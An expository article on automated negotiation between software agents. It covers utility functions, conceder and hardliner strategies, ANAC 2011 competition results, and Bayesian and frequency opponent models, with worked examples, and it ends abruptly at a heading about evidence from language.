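# Opponent modelling and strategy adaptation in automated negotiation

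## How automated negotiation works and what an agent does not know

Automated negotiation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that bargain. Each program, or agent, acts for a person or an organisation and exchanges offers with another agent until the two agree or run out of time. Research on such agents goes back to the early 1980s, and their proposed uses include online trade, calendar scheduling, traffic lights and the balancing of supply and demand in local power grids. In an early example, British Telecom needed work from its sales, design, legal and surveying departments and a credit check from an outside firm to quote a customer a price for a new network. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings modelled each department and the outside firm as an agent in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*. These agents bargained with one another over issues such as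 price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract.

An agent in this position knows what its own side wants but very little about the other side, which the field calls the opponent even when both stand to gain from a deal. The agent can infer some of the missing information from the opponent's offers, and *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys the ways of doing so. An opponent model is an agent's estimate of what its opponent wants, how it bids, when it will accept or when it must stop. Strategy adaptation is a change in how the agent itself bids or accepts, based on that estimate. People who bargain may exchange as few as ten offers and make up for it with talk and gesture, whereas two programs can exchange thousands in under a minute but usually have only those offers to learn from.

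### Issues, values and utilities

A negotiation problem starts from a set of issues that the parties have to settle and a set of possible values for each issue. An outcome picks one value for every issue. For example, a buyer and a seller might have to agree on a price of 100, 110 or 120 and a delivery time of 1, 2 or 3 weeks. The nine possible outcomes form the outcome space, written Ω. This space grows quickly with the number of issues. Ten issues with five values each give almost ten million outcomes, too many to rank one by one.

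For this reason most agents store their preferences as a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number, usually from 0 to 1. Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, use the additive form, which is also the commonest in the field:

u(ω) = Σ w(b) · w_b(v_b)

The sum runs over the issues b. The weight w(b) is how important issue b is to the agent, and the weights add up to 1. The score w_b(v_b) is the agent's rating of the value v_b on that issue, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

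Suppose the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and delivery 0.3, and wants a low price and fast delivery. The seller gives price 0.4 and delivery 0.6, and wants a high price and more time to deliver. On each issue the best value scores 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. The midpoint, a price of 110 with delivery in two weeks, gives the buyer 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the seller 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A price of 100 with delivery in three weeks gives the buyer 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and the seller 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Both do better than at the midpoint because each concedes on the issue it cares less about.

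| Price | Delivery | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 week | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 2 weeks | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.420 |
| 110 | 1 week | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.130 |
| 110 | 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 110 | 3 weeks | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.280 |
| 120 | 1 week | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| 120 | 2 weeks | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
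| 120 | 3 weeks | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other. The midpoint fails this test. Five outcomes pass it: the three at a price of 100, then 110 with three weeks, then 120 with three weeks. These make up the Pareto frontier, and along it one side can gain only at the other's expense. Efficiency alone therefore does not single out a fair deal, since an outcome that gives one side everything also lies on the frontier. The Nash bargaining solution is a common reference point for fairness. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, define it as the outcome with the highest product of the two utilities, which here is 100 with three weeks, at 0.42. (The general version first subtracts what each side would get without a deal. In the example that is zero.)

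Only an outsider who knows both utility functions can draw up such a table. The buyer and seller each see only their own column, so neither can tell from it which outcomes are efficient.

Additive utility functions treat every issue separately, so they cannot represent a buyer who tolerates slow delivery only at the lowest price. Non-linear utility functions can, but they make even a single offer harder to evaluate, and most standard methods for estimating hidden preferences assume the additive form.

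### Turns, deadlines and failure

Agents usually bargain under the alternating offers protocol, which goes back to the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of two players dividing a pie. One agent proposes a complete outcome. The other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and they take turns until one accepts or the deadline passes. Each such run is called a session. Renting and colleagues set the deadline at 40 rounds, and both agents receive 0 if they fail to agree in time.

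Giving no deal a utility of zero is a convention, and in practice a party may have a fallback that is worth more. The utility of that fallback is the party's reservation value, and a rational agent neither offers nor accepts anything worth less. If the buyer has another supplier whose terms are worth 0.4 to it, it rules out four of the nine outcomes, leaving five. If the seller also has another customer, worth 0.65 to it, it will consider only the three outcomes that give it 0.7 or more, and none of these is among the buyer's five. No deal is then possible, but neither agent can know this when the session opens.

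The deadline gives agents a reason to concede. Baarslag and colleagues point out in their survey that without one, an agent could simply try a large number of proposals to find out what its opponent likes. Some problems add a discount factor δ, which reduces the value of a late agreement. If time t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, a deal with initial value u is worth u · δ^t at time t. With δ = 0.5, a deal worth 0.7 at the start is worth only about 0.49 halfway through, slightly less than the midpoint deal would have been worth at the start.

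### Conceders, hardliners and matchers

The simplest bidding strategies look only at the clock. At each turn the agent computes a target utility and offers an outcome whose utility, for itself, is closest to it:

u(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) · (1 − F(t)), where F(t) = k + (1 − k) · t^(1/e)

Pmax and Pmin are the top and bottom of the range in which the agent makes its demands, and k sets how far below the top it opens. The exponent e determines how the target falls over time. If e is above 1, the target drops early and then levels off, and the agent is called a conceder. If e is below 1, the target stays high and drops near the end, and the agent is called a Boulware agent or a hardliner. Baarslag and colleagues reserve "hardliner" for the limiting case, an agent that always repeats its best offer. If e equals 1, the target falls in a straight line.

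Take two versions of the buyer, both with k = 0, Pmax = 1 and Pmin = 0.3, so that the formula becomes u(t) = 1 − 0.7 · t^(1/e). Give the conceder e = 2 and the hardliner e = 0.2. In a 40-round session they demand the following:

| | Round 20 (t = 0.5) | Round 36 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceder (e = 2) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Hardliner (e = 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.59 |

By halfway through the negotiation, the conceder is offering the midpoint, while the hardliner still asks for a price of 100 and delivery within a week. Both reach 0.3 at the deadline.

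Faratin and colleagues, who introduced these curves into automated negotiation, applied them to each issue separately, so the price moved along one curve and the delivery date along another. The version above applies the curve to the utility of the whole package. Several packages may be worth about the same to the agent, and a purely time-dependent agent chooses among them without considering which the opponent would prefer. At round 36 the hardliner's target is 0.59 and the nearest outcome is 110 with one week, worth 0.65 to the buyer and only 0.2 to the seller. The offer of 100 with three weeks would have been better for both.

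A matcher bases its offers on the opponent's behaviour rather than on time. It answers concessions with concessions, as in the game strategy tit-for-tat, and concedes nothing if the opponent doesn't. Faratin and colleagues define three variants. The first copies the opponent's last move in proportion. If the seller cuts its price from 120 to 110, the buyer multiplies its own last price by 120/110 and goes from 100 to about 109. The second copies the absolute change, here 10, with a small random adjustment to help the agents out of a deadlock. The third averages the opponent's proportional changes over several recent offers. All three rely on the opponent's earlier offers, so a matcher must open the session using some other rule.

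Matching concessions gets harder when there are several issues, because the buyer knows how much utility it gains from a concession but not how much the seller gives up. Suppose the seller first offers a price of 120 with delivery in three weeks. If it cuts the price to 100, it gives up 0.4 of its own utility and the buyer gains 0.7. If it instead shortens delivery to one week, it gives up 0.6 and the buyer gains 0.3. A buyer that matches by its own utility function would concede more than twice as much in return for the price cut, even though the seller gave up less for it. Later matching agents therefore add a model of the opponent's preferences, which also helps them make offers closer to the Pareto frontier.

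### Bidding, modelling and accepting

Most agents share a design that Baarslag (2016), in *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents*, divides into a bidding strategy for choosing what to bid, an opponent model for estimating what the opponent wants, and an acceptance strategy for deciding when to accept. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues examined 21 competition agents and found that most fit this division, although their designers had not built them with it in mind.

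The parts work in a fixed order. Suppose the hardline buyer, at round 36, receives an offer of 110 with three weeks. It first adds the offer to its record and updates its opponent model. The bidding strategy then collects outcomes whose value to the buyer is close to its current target, here 110 with one week (0.65) and 100 with three weeks (0.7). The opponent model estimates what each is worth to the seller, and if the estimate is reasonably accurate, the buyer picks 100 with three weeks. The acceptance strategy then compares the seller's offer, worth 0.35 to the buyer, with this counter-offer. A common rule, already present in Faratin and colleagues' model, is to accept when the incoming offer is worth more than one's own next offer. The seller's offer is worth less, so the buyer rejects it and sends the counter-offer.

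Acceptance comes last because rules of this kind compare the opponent's offer with the agent's counter-offer. The division also helps locate faults. An agent may predict its opponent's preferences well and still earn little because its bidding strategy concedes too quickly, and a tournament average would not show which part caused the poor result.

Those 21 agents came from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an international tournament held every year since 2010, most recently in Bremen in August 2026. Researchers use its entries as standard test opponents. For many years the competition ran on GENIUS (General Environment for Negotiation with Intelligent multi-purpose Usage Simulation), a Java platform that simulates sessions and whole tournaments and provides tools to analyse them. According to *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), ANAC and GENIUS together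 gave researchers a test bed of more than 100 agents and negotiation scenarios. The competition's negotiation league now uses a newer platform, NegMAS, which can still run GENIUS agents through a software bridge.

### What stays hidden

Under the league's latest rules, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), each agent knows the issues, the number of rounds, its own utility function and its own reservation value. It does not know the opponent's utility function, reservation value, bidding strategy or acceptance rule. In other settings the deadline is private too. Each of Faratin and colleagues' agents has its own time limit, so an opponent may leave while an agent is waiting for it to concede.

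Negotiators keep this information secret because an opponent could use it to take most of the gain from a deal. If the buyer and the seller both disclosed their weights, they could immediately find the efficient deal, 100 with three weeks. But a seller who learned that the buyer would accept any deal worth more than 0.3 to it could hold out for 110 with three weeks, which is worth 0.8 to the seller and 0.35 to the buyer.

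So the buyer has to work from the seller's offers, which are ambiguous. An opening offer of 120 and three weeks shows which value the seller likes best on each issue, but not which issue matters more to it. If the seller has not moved by round 20, it may be a hardliner that will concede in the last few rounds, it may never concede, or it may be a matcher that has not moved because the buyer has not. The offers so far would be the same in all three cases, but only a matcher would respond to a concession from the buyer.

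## Why the best strategy depends on the opponent

The buyer needs to tell these opponents apart only if it would bargain differently with each. Suppose it can hold firm or concede, and its opponent is either a conceder or a hardliner. Holding firm earns the buyer 0.9 against a conceder, which gives way, and 0 against a hardliner, because the deadline passes without a deal. Conceding earns it 0.6 against a conceder, which meets it partway, and 0.5 against a hardliner.

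| | Against a conceder | Against a hardliner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Concede | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Better choice for each opponent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The averages assume that the two kinds of opponent are equally likely. Conceding is then the better fixed strategy, at 0.55. A buyer that always knew which opponent it faced would earn 0.70, so perfect adaptation is worth 0.15. For any set of strategies s and any population of opponents o, the same quantity is

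value of adaptation = E[max u(s, o)] − max E[u(s, o)]

where E is the average over opponents and each maximum is over strategies. The first term is the score of an oracle selector, an imaginary agent that always picks the right strategy for the opponent in front of it. The second is the score of the single best strategy, the one with the highest average. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if one strategy is best against every opponent in the population.

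The gain from adapting also depends on how common each type of opponent is. If nine opponents in ten are conceders, holding firm averages 0.81 and perfect adaptation averages 0.86, a gain of 0.05. In this example the gain peaks at about 0.19, when 62.5% of opponents are conceders and the two fixed strategies do equally well.

Real agents misidentify opponents. If the buyer mistakes a conceder for a hardliner, or the reverse, with probability q, it earns 0.9(1 − q) + 0.6q against a conceder and 0.5(1 − q) against a hardliner. The average of the two is 0.70 − 0.4q, which beats the 0.55 from always conceding only if q is below 0.375. A buyer that guesses the opponent's type at random (q = 0.5) averages 0.50, less than it would earn by always conceding.

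The buyer loses 0.5 by holding firm against a hardliner but only 0.3 by conceding to a conceder, compared with the right choice in each case. It should therefore hold firm only if it is more than 62.5% confident that it faces a conceder. Identification must also be more accurate when one kind of opponent is more common. If nine in ten opponents are conceders, adapting helps only if q is below about 0.16. These figures don't account for the rounds that the buyer would use to identify its opponent in a real session.

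### A proof that no policy is always best

Researchers have long observed that the ranking of strategies changes with the setting. Both *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (2021) and *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (2022) start from the premise that no single strategy is best everywhere. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, proved a version of this for two games they use to test language models. In the first, a seller with a private production cost and a buyer with a private budget haggle over a price. In the second, each side has plenty of a resource it values little and not much of one it values highly, so both gain by swapping. Each turn consists of a formal move, such as a proposal or an acceptance, and a free-text message.

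Their Proposition 4.1 compares policies for a single session with the best response to each opponent, which is the strategy that earns most against that opponent. No policy earns as much as the best response against every opponent, and for any policy there is an opponent against which it earns at most 1/M of what the best response earns, where M is the number of possible messages. A policy here is a complete rule for how to act after any sequence of moves, so the result also covers agents that adapt during the session.

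The proof takes an arbitrary policy and the opening message that policy is least likely to send. With M possible messages, the policy sends this one with probability at most 1/M. The proof then constructs an opponent that treats the message as a password. The opponent accepts a proposal if it arrives with the password and leaves the opponent no worse off; otherwise it rejects the proposal and ends the session. An agent that knew the password could take the whole surplus, which is 20 in the experiments, where the cost is 43 and the budget is 63. With a thousand possible messages, the original policy would average at most 0.02.

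An agent is unlikely to meet this opponent, and one that did could not adapt to it within the session, because the first wrong message ends the session. The factor of M also comes entirely from the free text. If agents exchange only offers, as they do in ANAC, M is 1 and the bound rules out nothing. The first part of the proposition still holds for more realistic opponents. Suppose one buyer accepts any opening price up to 63 and another walks away from anything above 50. No opening price is best against both for a seller with a cost of 43, because opening at 63 earns 20 from the first buyer and nothing from the second, while opening at 50 earns 7 from each.

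However, the proposition concerns the worst opponent that could be constructed for a given policy. A fixed strategy may still do well on average against the opponents an agent is likely to meet. How much it loses depends on the population of opponents and has to be measured. When Liu and colleagues gave language models seven different bargaining styles, none was best throughout.

### The 2011 competition

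Researchers have closely studied the agents from ANAC's second edition. Eighteen agents entered and eight reached the final, where each pair negotiated eight problems in both roles, with three minutes per session. The agents began every session with no information about the opponent, even if they had met it before. In *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) repeated the final 30 times to get reliable averages.

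The agent HardHeaded won with an average utility of 0.749. It lowers its demands along a preset curve, whatever the opponent does. It models the opponent's preferences, but uses the model only to choose among offers that are about equally good for itself. The runner-up, Gahboninho, scored 0.740 and is much more adaptive. It concedes slightly in its first few offers to find out whether the opponent is trying to learn from its behaviour. If the opponent seems willing to adapt or concede, Gahboninho gives up almost nothing from then on. Gahboninho yields if the opponent is even tougher than it is, to avoid ending without a deal.

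To compare how the finalists treat different opponents, the analysis uses a method from Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*. Each agent bargains with two simple test opponents, a conceder whose demands fall in a straight line and a hardliner that only ever repeats its best offer. The agent's concession rate is

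CR = (1 − m) / (1 − f)

where m is the lowest utility the agent demanded at any point, and f is what it would get from the opponent's favourite outcome. The rate is 0 for an agent that never moves and 1 for one that gives in completely. One problem in the final has only three outcomes: a fair one worth 0.3 to each side, and two selfish ones worth 1 to one side and 0.16 to the other. An agent that proposes the fair outcome, and nothing worse for itself, has a concession rate of 0.7/0.84, or about 0.83.

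The two rates together give four types. A competitor concedes little to either opponent, and an agent of the conceder type concedes a lot to both. A matcher concedes to the conceder and stays firm against the hardliner. An inverter does the opposite: it exploits the conceder and yields to the hardliner. An ordinary Boulware agent counts as an inverter, since it gives way completely at the deadline if its opponent has not moved. The eight finalists had these rates:

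| Agent | Score in the final | Concession rate against the conceder | Concession rate against the hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.678 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

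None of them is a clear matcher. Even Nice Tit-for-Tat concedes most of the way to a hardliner, because it concedes more as time runs out. A simpler tit-for-tat agent in the 2011 classification study behaved like a matcher, with rates of 0.42 and 0.01. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker suggest that such agents are rare in the competition because they do not exploit conceders.

Agents that conceded less scored higher against the conceder, and the concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in scores among the finalists and some standard test agents. Against the hardliner, agents that conceded more scored higher, but the concession rate accounted for only 20% of the variation. An agent can score against an opponent that never moves only by giving in fully, so the result also depends on whether the agent is willing to accept the opponent's offer. In a tournament, giving in to a hardliner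 also raises a rival's score.

The scores for each pairing look like a milder version of the opening example. Against IAMhaggler2011, which conceded the most when playing the conceder, HardHeaded earned 0.913 and TheNegotiator 0.793. The order reverses when the opponent is HardHeaded. TheNegotiator, which eventually gives in, earned 0.651 against it, while HardHeaded earned 0.576 against a copy of itself. Six different agents had the highest score against at least one of the eight possible opponents.

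Yet the differences are often small. Suppose all eight finalists are equally likely as opponents, including a copy of the agent itself. Based on the pairwise scores, a selector that always picked the best strategy for the opponent would average 0.758, only 0.022 more than Gahboninho, the best single strategy, at 0.736. This gain leaves out some of what adaptation contributes, since most of the finalists already adapt during a session and the selector can choose only among these eight. The scores are also averages over eight problems, and a selector that took the problem into account could gain more. Still, a good all-round agent leaves much less room for improvement than the 0.15 in the opening example.

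### What happens when players can switch

A tournament ranking depends on who entered. Baarslag and colleagues therefore treated the average scores as payoffs in a game in which every player picks one of the eight finalist strategies. Starting from each possible combination, they let one player at a time switch to whichever strategy would raise its score the most, if the gain was statistically significant. A combination from which no player would switch is a Nash equilibrium. It is called an empirical equilibrium here because the payoffs come from simulations.

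With two players, there was no pair of strategies from which neither player could gain by switching. Suppose one player uses Gahboninho and the other uses Nice Tit-for-Tat. The first can raise its score from 0.728 to 0.793 by switching to AgentK2. The second can then raise its score from 0.683 to 0.744 by switching to Gahboninho, after which the first can go from 0.633 to 0.716 by switching to Nice Tit-for-Tat. The players have now swapped their original strategies, and the cycle can repeat. Every starting pair eventually led into this cycle, which does not include HardHeaded, the strategy that had won the tournament.

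In tournaments of eight players, the analysis found one equilibrium, with seven players using Gahboninho and one using Nice Tit-for-Tat. Of the 6,435 possible line-ups, 37% led to this equilibrium. The rest ended in a cycle in which the players using HardHeaded scored highest. Gahboninho seems more robust than HardHeaded, since it also won the qualifying round against a larger and weaker field.

The best strategy also depended on the negotiation problem. On a problem about choosing groceries, where most outcomes were poor for both sides and late deals lost value, 54% of line-ups led to an equilibrium in which everyone used IAMhaggler2011, one of the more cooperative agents. Such problems had less influence on the tournament's final ranking than their number suggests, because on six of the eight problems the worst agent earned at least 80% of what the best did. The other two, where the parties'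 interests conflicted most, therefore had a large influence.

### Two hardliners and the game of chicken

Energy, one of those two problems, is a negotiation between an electricity distributor and a large customer over how much the customer will cut its consumption in each of eight periods. At least one side has to give up a lot to reach a deal. Two HardHeaded agents never reached one, so both scored zero. From every starting line-up, switching strategies led to the same equilibrium of seven Gahboninho players and one HardHeaded player. The lone HardHeaded player scored highest, but a second player would have lowered its own score by copying it.

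Baarslag and colleagues compare this to the Hawk–Dove game, better known as chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. The table at the start of this section becomes a game of chicken if the opponent has the same two options and the same payoffs as the buyer:

| Buyer / seller | Seller holds firm | Seller concedes |
|---|---|---|
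| Buyer holds firm | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Buyer concedes | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.6 |

In two equilibria, one side always holds firm and the other always concedes. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which it holds firm, and without communication they may fail to coordinate. In a third, symmetric equilibrium, each side concedes with probability 0.625 and otherwise holds firm. Each then earns about 0.56 on average, less than the 0.6 it would earn if both conceded, and about 14% of sessions end without a deal.

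Baarslag and colleagues attribute HardHeaded's win partly to the other finalists, most of which eventually adapted to its demands. An inflexible agent does well as long as most of its opponents are flexible, and each new inflexible agent makes the strategy less effective.

### The case for not modelling the opponent

An agent could avoid having to identify its opponent by choosing a strategy that is safe against anyone. This works very well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. The agent therefore needs no opponent model, and no opponent can exploit it by misleading such a model. Liu and colleagues cite the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a system that plays against itself to learn such a strategy.

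Bargaining offers some support for the idea too. In the opening example, always conceding guarantees at least 0.5, and it beats an adaptive agent that is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. A more sophisticated example is MiCRO, a competition agent that does no opponent modelling. It ranks the outcomes by its own utility and moves down to the next one only when the opponent has made a new offer. It is a kind of matcher, but it never estimates what an offer is worth to the other side. It competes well against much more complex agents, so a strong agent evidently does not need an opponent model. Even so, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), which extends the approach to more than two parties, credits opponent modelling with making strategies more robust and agreements more efficient.

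But the guarantee is much weaker in bargaining than in Go. Any opponent can refuse every offer and leave the agent with no more than its fallback, so every strategy that avoids deals worse than the fallback has the same worst case. The agent can't choose among these strategies by their worst case alone. Following an equilibrium strategy isn't safe either, because there may be several equilibria. In the game of chicken, the buyer holds firm in one equilibrium and the seller holds firm in the other. If both hold firm, the buyer earns nothing.

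A cautious strategy can also miss gains when both sides could benefit. Liu and colleagues argue that policies built to withstand the worst opponent can be too conservative in games that mix cooperation with competition. In the opening example, always conceding gives up 0.3 against every conceder. Both parties can also lose out, as in the earlier negotiation over price and delivery. If the buyer assumed that the seller's preferences were exactly opposed to its own, it would conclude that no outcome could be better for both than the midpoint, and it would have no reason to look for the deal at 100 with three weeks, which both prefer.

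Opponents may not play the equilibrium. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to bargain against simple scripted agents and against each other. In some cases the networks learned to force fairer deals with non-credible threats, which would hurt the side that carried them out. One example is refusing a small but positive share in the last round, which leaves both sides with nothing. Classical game theory assumes that a rational player would take the small share, and an agent that relied on this assumption could demand too much and lose the deal. Chang also notes that it is hard to build one agent that plays well against many types of opponent, and that the field has focused more on adaptive agents that exploit particular opponents than on optimal play.

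## Inferring an opponent's preferences and strategy from its offers

Agents that model their opponents usually start with preferences, because an opponent's moves are hard to interpret without knowing what it wants. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, note that a session typically lasts only about 5 to 30 moves and that a single offer carries little information. Preference models therefore rely on assumptions about how opponents bargain, and they become inaccurate when an opponent bargains differently.

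### Bayesian models

A Bayesian model starts from a list of hypotheses about the opponent's preferences, gives each one a probability and revises the probabilities after every offer. In Hindriks and Tykhonov's version, a hypothesis combines a ranking of the issues by importance with a shape for the opponent's ratings on each issue. The ratings may rise in a straight line from the lowest value to the highest, fall in a straight line, or peak at some value in between. The ranking determines the weights:

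w_i = 2r_i / (n(n + 1))

Here n is the number of issues and r_i is the rank of issue i, from 1 for the least important to n for the most important. With two issues the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. These weights are rough, but a ranking is often enough to find a good trade. The shapes are rough too, but the model averages over all hypotheses in proportion to their probability, and a mixture of simple shapes can approximate a more complicated one.

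Price and delivery, with three values each, give 2 rankings of the issues and 3 shapes for each issue, or 18 hypotheses. Five issues with five values each give 120 rankings and 5 shapes for each issue, or 375,000 hypotheses. Because the number grows so quickly, Hindriks and Tykhonov also developed a scalable version that learns the weights and the ratings separately.

To test a hypothesis against an offer, the model needs to know roughly how much the offer is worth to the opponent. It can't observe this, so it assumes that the opponent opens with its best outcome and then gives up a constant amount per turn:

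u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t

Each hypothesis h implies its own utility u(b_t | h) for the offer b_t at turn t. The closer this is to the assumed utility, the more probable the offer is under that hypothesis:

P(b_t | h) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u(b_t | h) − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

The parameter σ sets how far the opponent may stray from the assumed line. A small σ makes the model learn faster, but it also makes a wrong assumption more harmful. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each hypothesis, where the sum runs over all hypotheses g:

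P(h | b_t) = P(b_t | h) · P(h) / Σ P(b_t | g) · P(g)

Suppose the seller offers (120, 3), (110, 3), (110, 3) and (100, 3), where the first number is the price and the second is the delivery time in weeks. To keep the example short, let the buyer already know that the seller wants a high price and slow delivery, so that only the ranking is uncertain. With σ = 0.2 and the opening offer at turn 0, the update runs as follows:

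| Offer | Assumed utility | Utility if price matters more | Utility if delivery matters more | Probability that delivery matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (120, 3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (110, 3) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| (110, 3) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| (100, 3) | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The price cuts suggest that the seller cares more about delivery, since they would have lowered its utility much more if it cared mainly about price. The opening offer doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses, because the seller's best outcome has a utility of 1 under any weights. Averaging the two hypotheses gives weights of 0.34 for price and 0.66 for delivery, close to the true 0.4 and 0.6.

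The assumption of steady concessions misleads the buyer when the seller is a hardliner. Suppose the seller keeps repeating (120, 3), and the buyer starts with equal probabilities for all 18 hypotheses. The assumed utility falls by 0.05 a turn, so the model gradually shifts probability towards hypotheses under which this offer is mediocre for the seller. By the eighth identical offer, for any value of σ, the true hypothesis is less probable than one in which the seller cares mainly about price and wants fast delivery.

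### Frequency models

Frequency models make no assumption about how fast the opponent concedes. They assume that it is reluctant to change its offer on issues it cares about, so an issue that rarely changes is probably important. HardHeaded, which won the 2011 competition, uses such a model. In a simple version, both weights start at 0.5 and an issue gains 0.1 each time it stays the same between offers. In the seller's four offers, the price stays the same once and the delivery time three times, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.43 and 0.57. The true weights are 0.4 and 0.6.

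These models also rate the values of each issue by how often the opponent offers them. Agent Smith, another competition agent, uses the same counts to estimate both weights and ratings. Its weight for an issue is the share of offers that contain the issue's most frequent value, again scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Its rating for a value is the value's count divided by the count for the issue's most frequent value. Half of the seller's offers have a price of 110 and all have delivery in three weeks, so the weights are 0.33 for price and 0.67 for delivery. But the model rates 110 as the seller's favourite price, at 1, and rates 100 and 120 at only 0.5 each, although the seller wants 120.

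The rule for weights can fail when the more important issue has more possible values. Suppose a different seller gives price a weight of 0.6, can charge any whole number from 100 to 120, and can deliver in either one week or three. Cutting the price by 1 lowers this seller's utility by 0.03, while faster delivery lowers it by 0.4. If the seller wants to concede slowly, it will cut the price a little at a time and leave the delivery time alone. After offers of 120, 119, 118 and 117, all with three weeks, the simple rule gives price 0.5 and delivery 0.8, or 0.38 and 0.62 after scaling, while the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With the same settings as before, the Bayesian model barely gets the order right, with a probability of 0.54 that price matters more.

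The rule also gives no information about the weights if the opponent always repeats one offer or changes every issue at every turn. Agents that follow a separate concession curve for each issue, like those of Faratin and colleagues, can do the latter.

### Does a better preference model lead to better deals?

Researchers evaluate preference models by their accuracy or by the results of the agents that use them. To measure accuracy, Baarslag and colleagues recommend either counting the pairs of outcomes that the model ranks in the wrong order or calculating the correlation between the estimated and true utilities of all outcomes. For Agent Smith's model and the original seller, the correlation is 0.70, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

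Even so, the model is good enough for the choice the hardline buyer faced at round 36, between 110 with one week and 100 with three weeks. Their estimated values to the seller are 0.33 and 0.83, and their true values are 0.2 and 0.6. The ranking is the same, so the buyer would choose correctly.

An opponent model can become less accurate as it receives more offers. In *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations*, Hendrikx found that most models became less accurate during a session, even against simple time-dependent opponents. This can happen to a Bayesian model, for example, when a hardliner keeps repeating one offer.

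Hendrikx, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker tested how much preference models improve results by giving different models to four time-dependent agents. The agents faced eight opponents on seven negotiation problems, which had between 27 and 188,160 outcomes. The agents used their model only to choose among outcomes that were about equally good for themselves. For comparison, they also played without a model and with a perfect model containing the opponent's true preferences. Half of the experiment had a three-minute deadline, so a slow model left less time for exchanging offers. The other half limited the number of rounds instead, so the agents could take as long as they liked to update their models.

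| Preference model | Average utility, three-minute deadline | Average rounds, three-minute deadline | Average utility, limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.7285 | 7,220 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 7,218 | 0.7196 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 7,004 | 0.7111 |
| Agent Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 4,745 | 0.7199 |
| None | 0.7125 | 7,352 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian | 0.7077 | 4,836 | 0.7124 |

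With the three-minute deadline, perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences raised average utility by only 0.016. HardHeaded's model achieved 84% of this gain, so a perfect model would have added only 0.0025 more. Deals made with HardHeaded's model were also slightly earlier and closer to the Pareto frontier than deals made without a model.

Computing time greatly affected some models' results. Agent Smith's model was the best of the realistic ones when time didn't matter, but under the three-minute deadline it reduced the number of rounds by about a third and lost most of its advantage. The scalable Bayesian model also improved results when time didn't matter, but made them worse under the deadline. But speed doesn't fully explain the success of frequency models, since they beat the Bayesian models even when computing time didn't matter.

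The average gain is small, but it was larger on some problems and against some opponents. The gain from perfect knowledge was about 0.001 on the smallest problems and 0.041 on the largest, where an agent without a model is less likely to come across an efficient offer. It was 0.068 against Gahboninho and 0.040 against IAMcrazyHaggler, which makes random offers, but less than 0.01 against each of the other six opponents. One of these was HardHeaded, which uses its own preference model and so may already make efficient offers. HardHeaded's frequency model was almost as good as perfect knowledge against IAMcrazyHaggler, while both Bayesian models did slightly worse than no model, because random offers don't follow a concession curve.

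None of the four agents used its opponent model to adjust how fast it conceded. These gains therefore come only from finding better trades and don't include anything an agent might gain by adapting its strategy.

### Evidence from language

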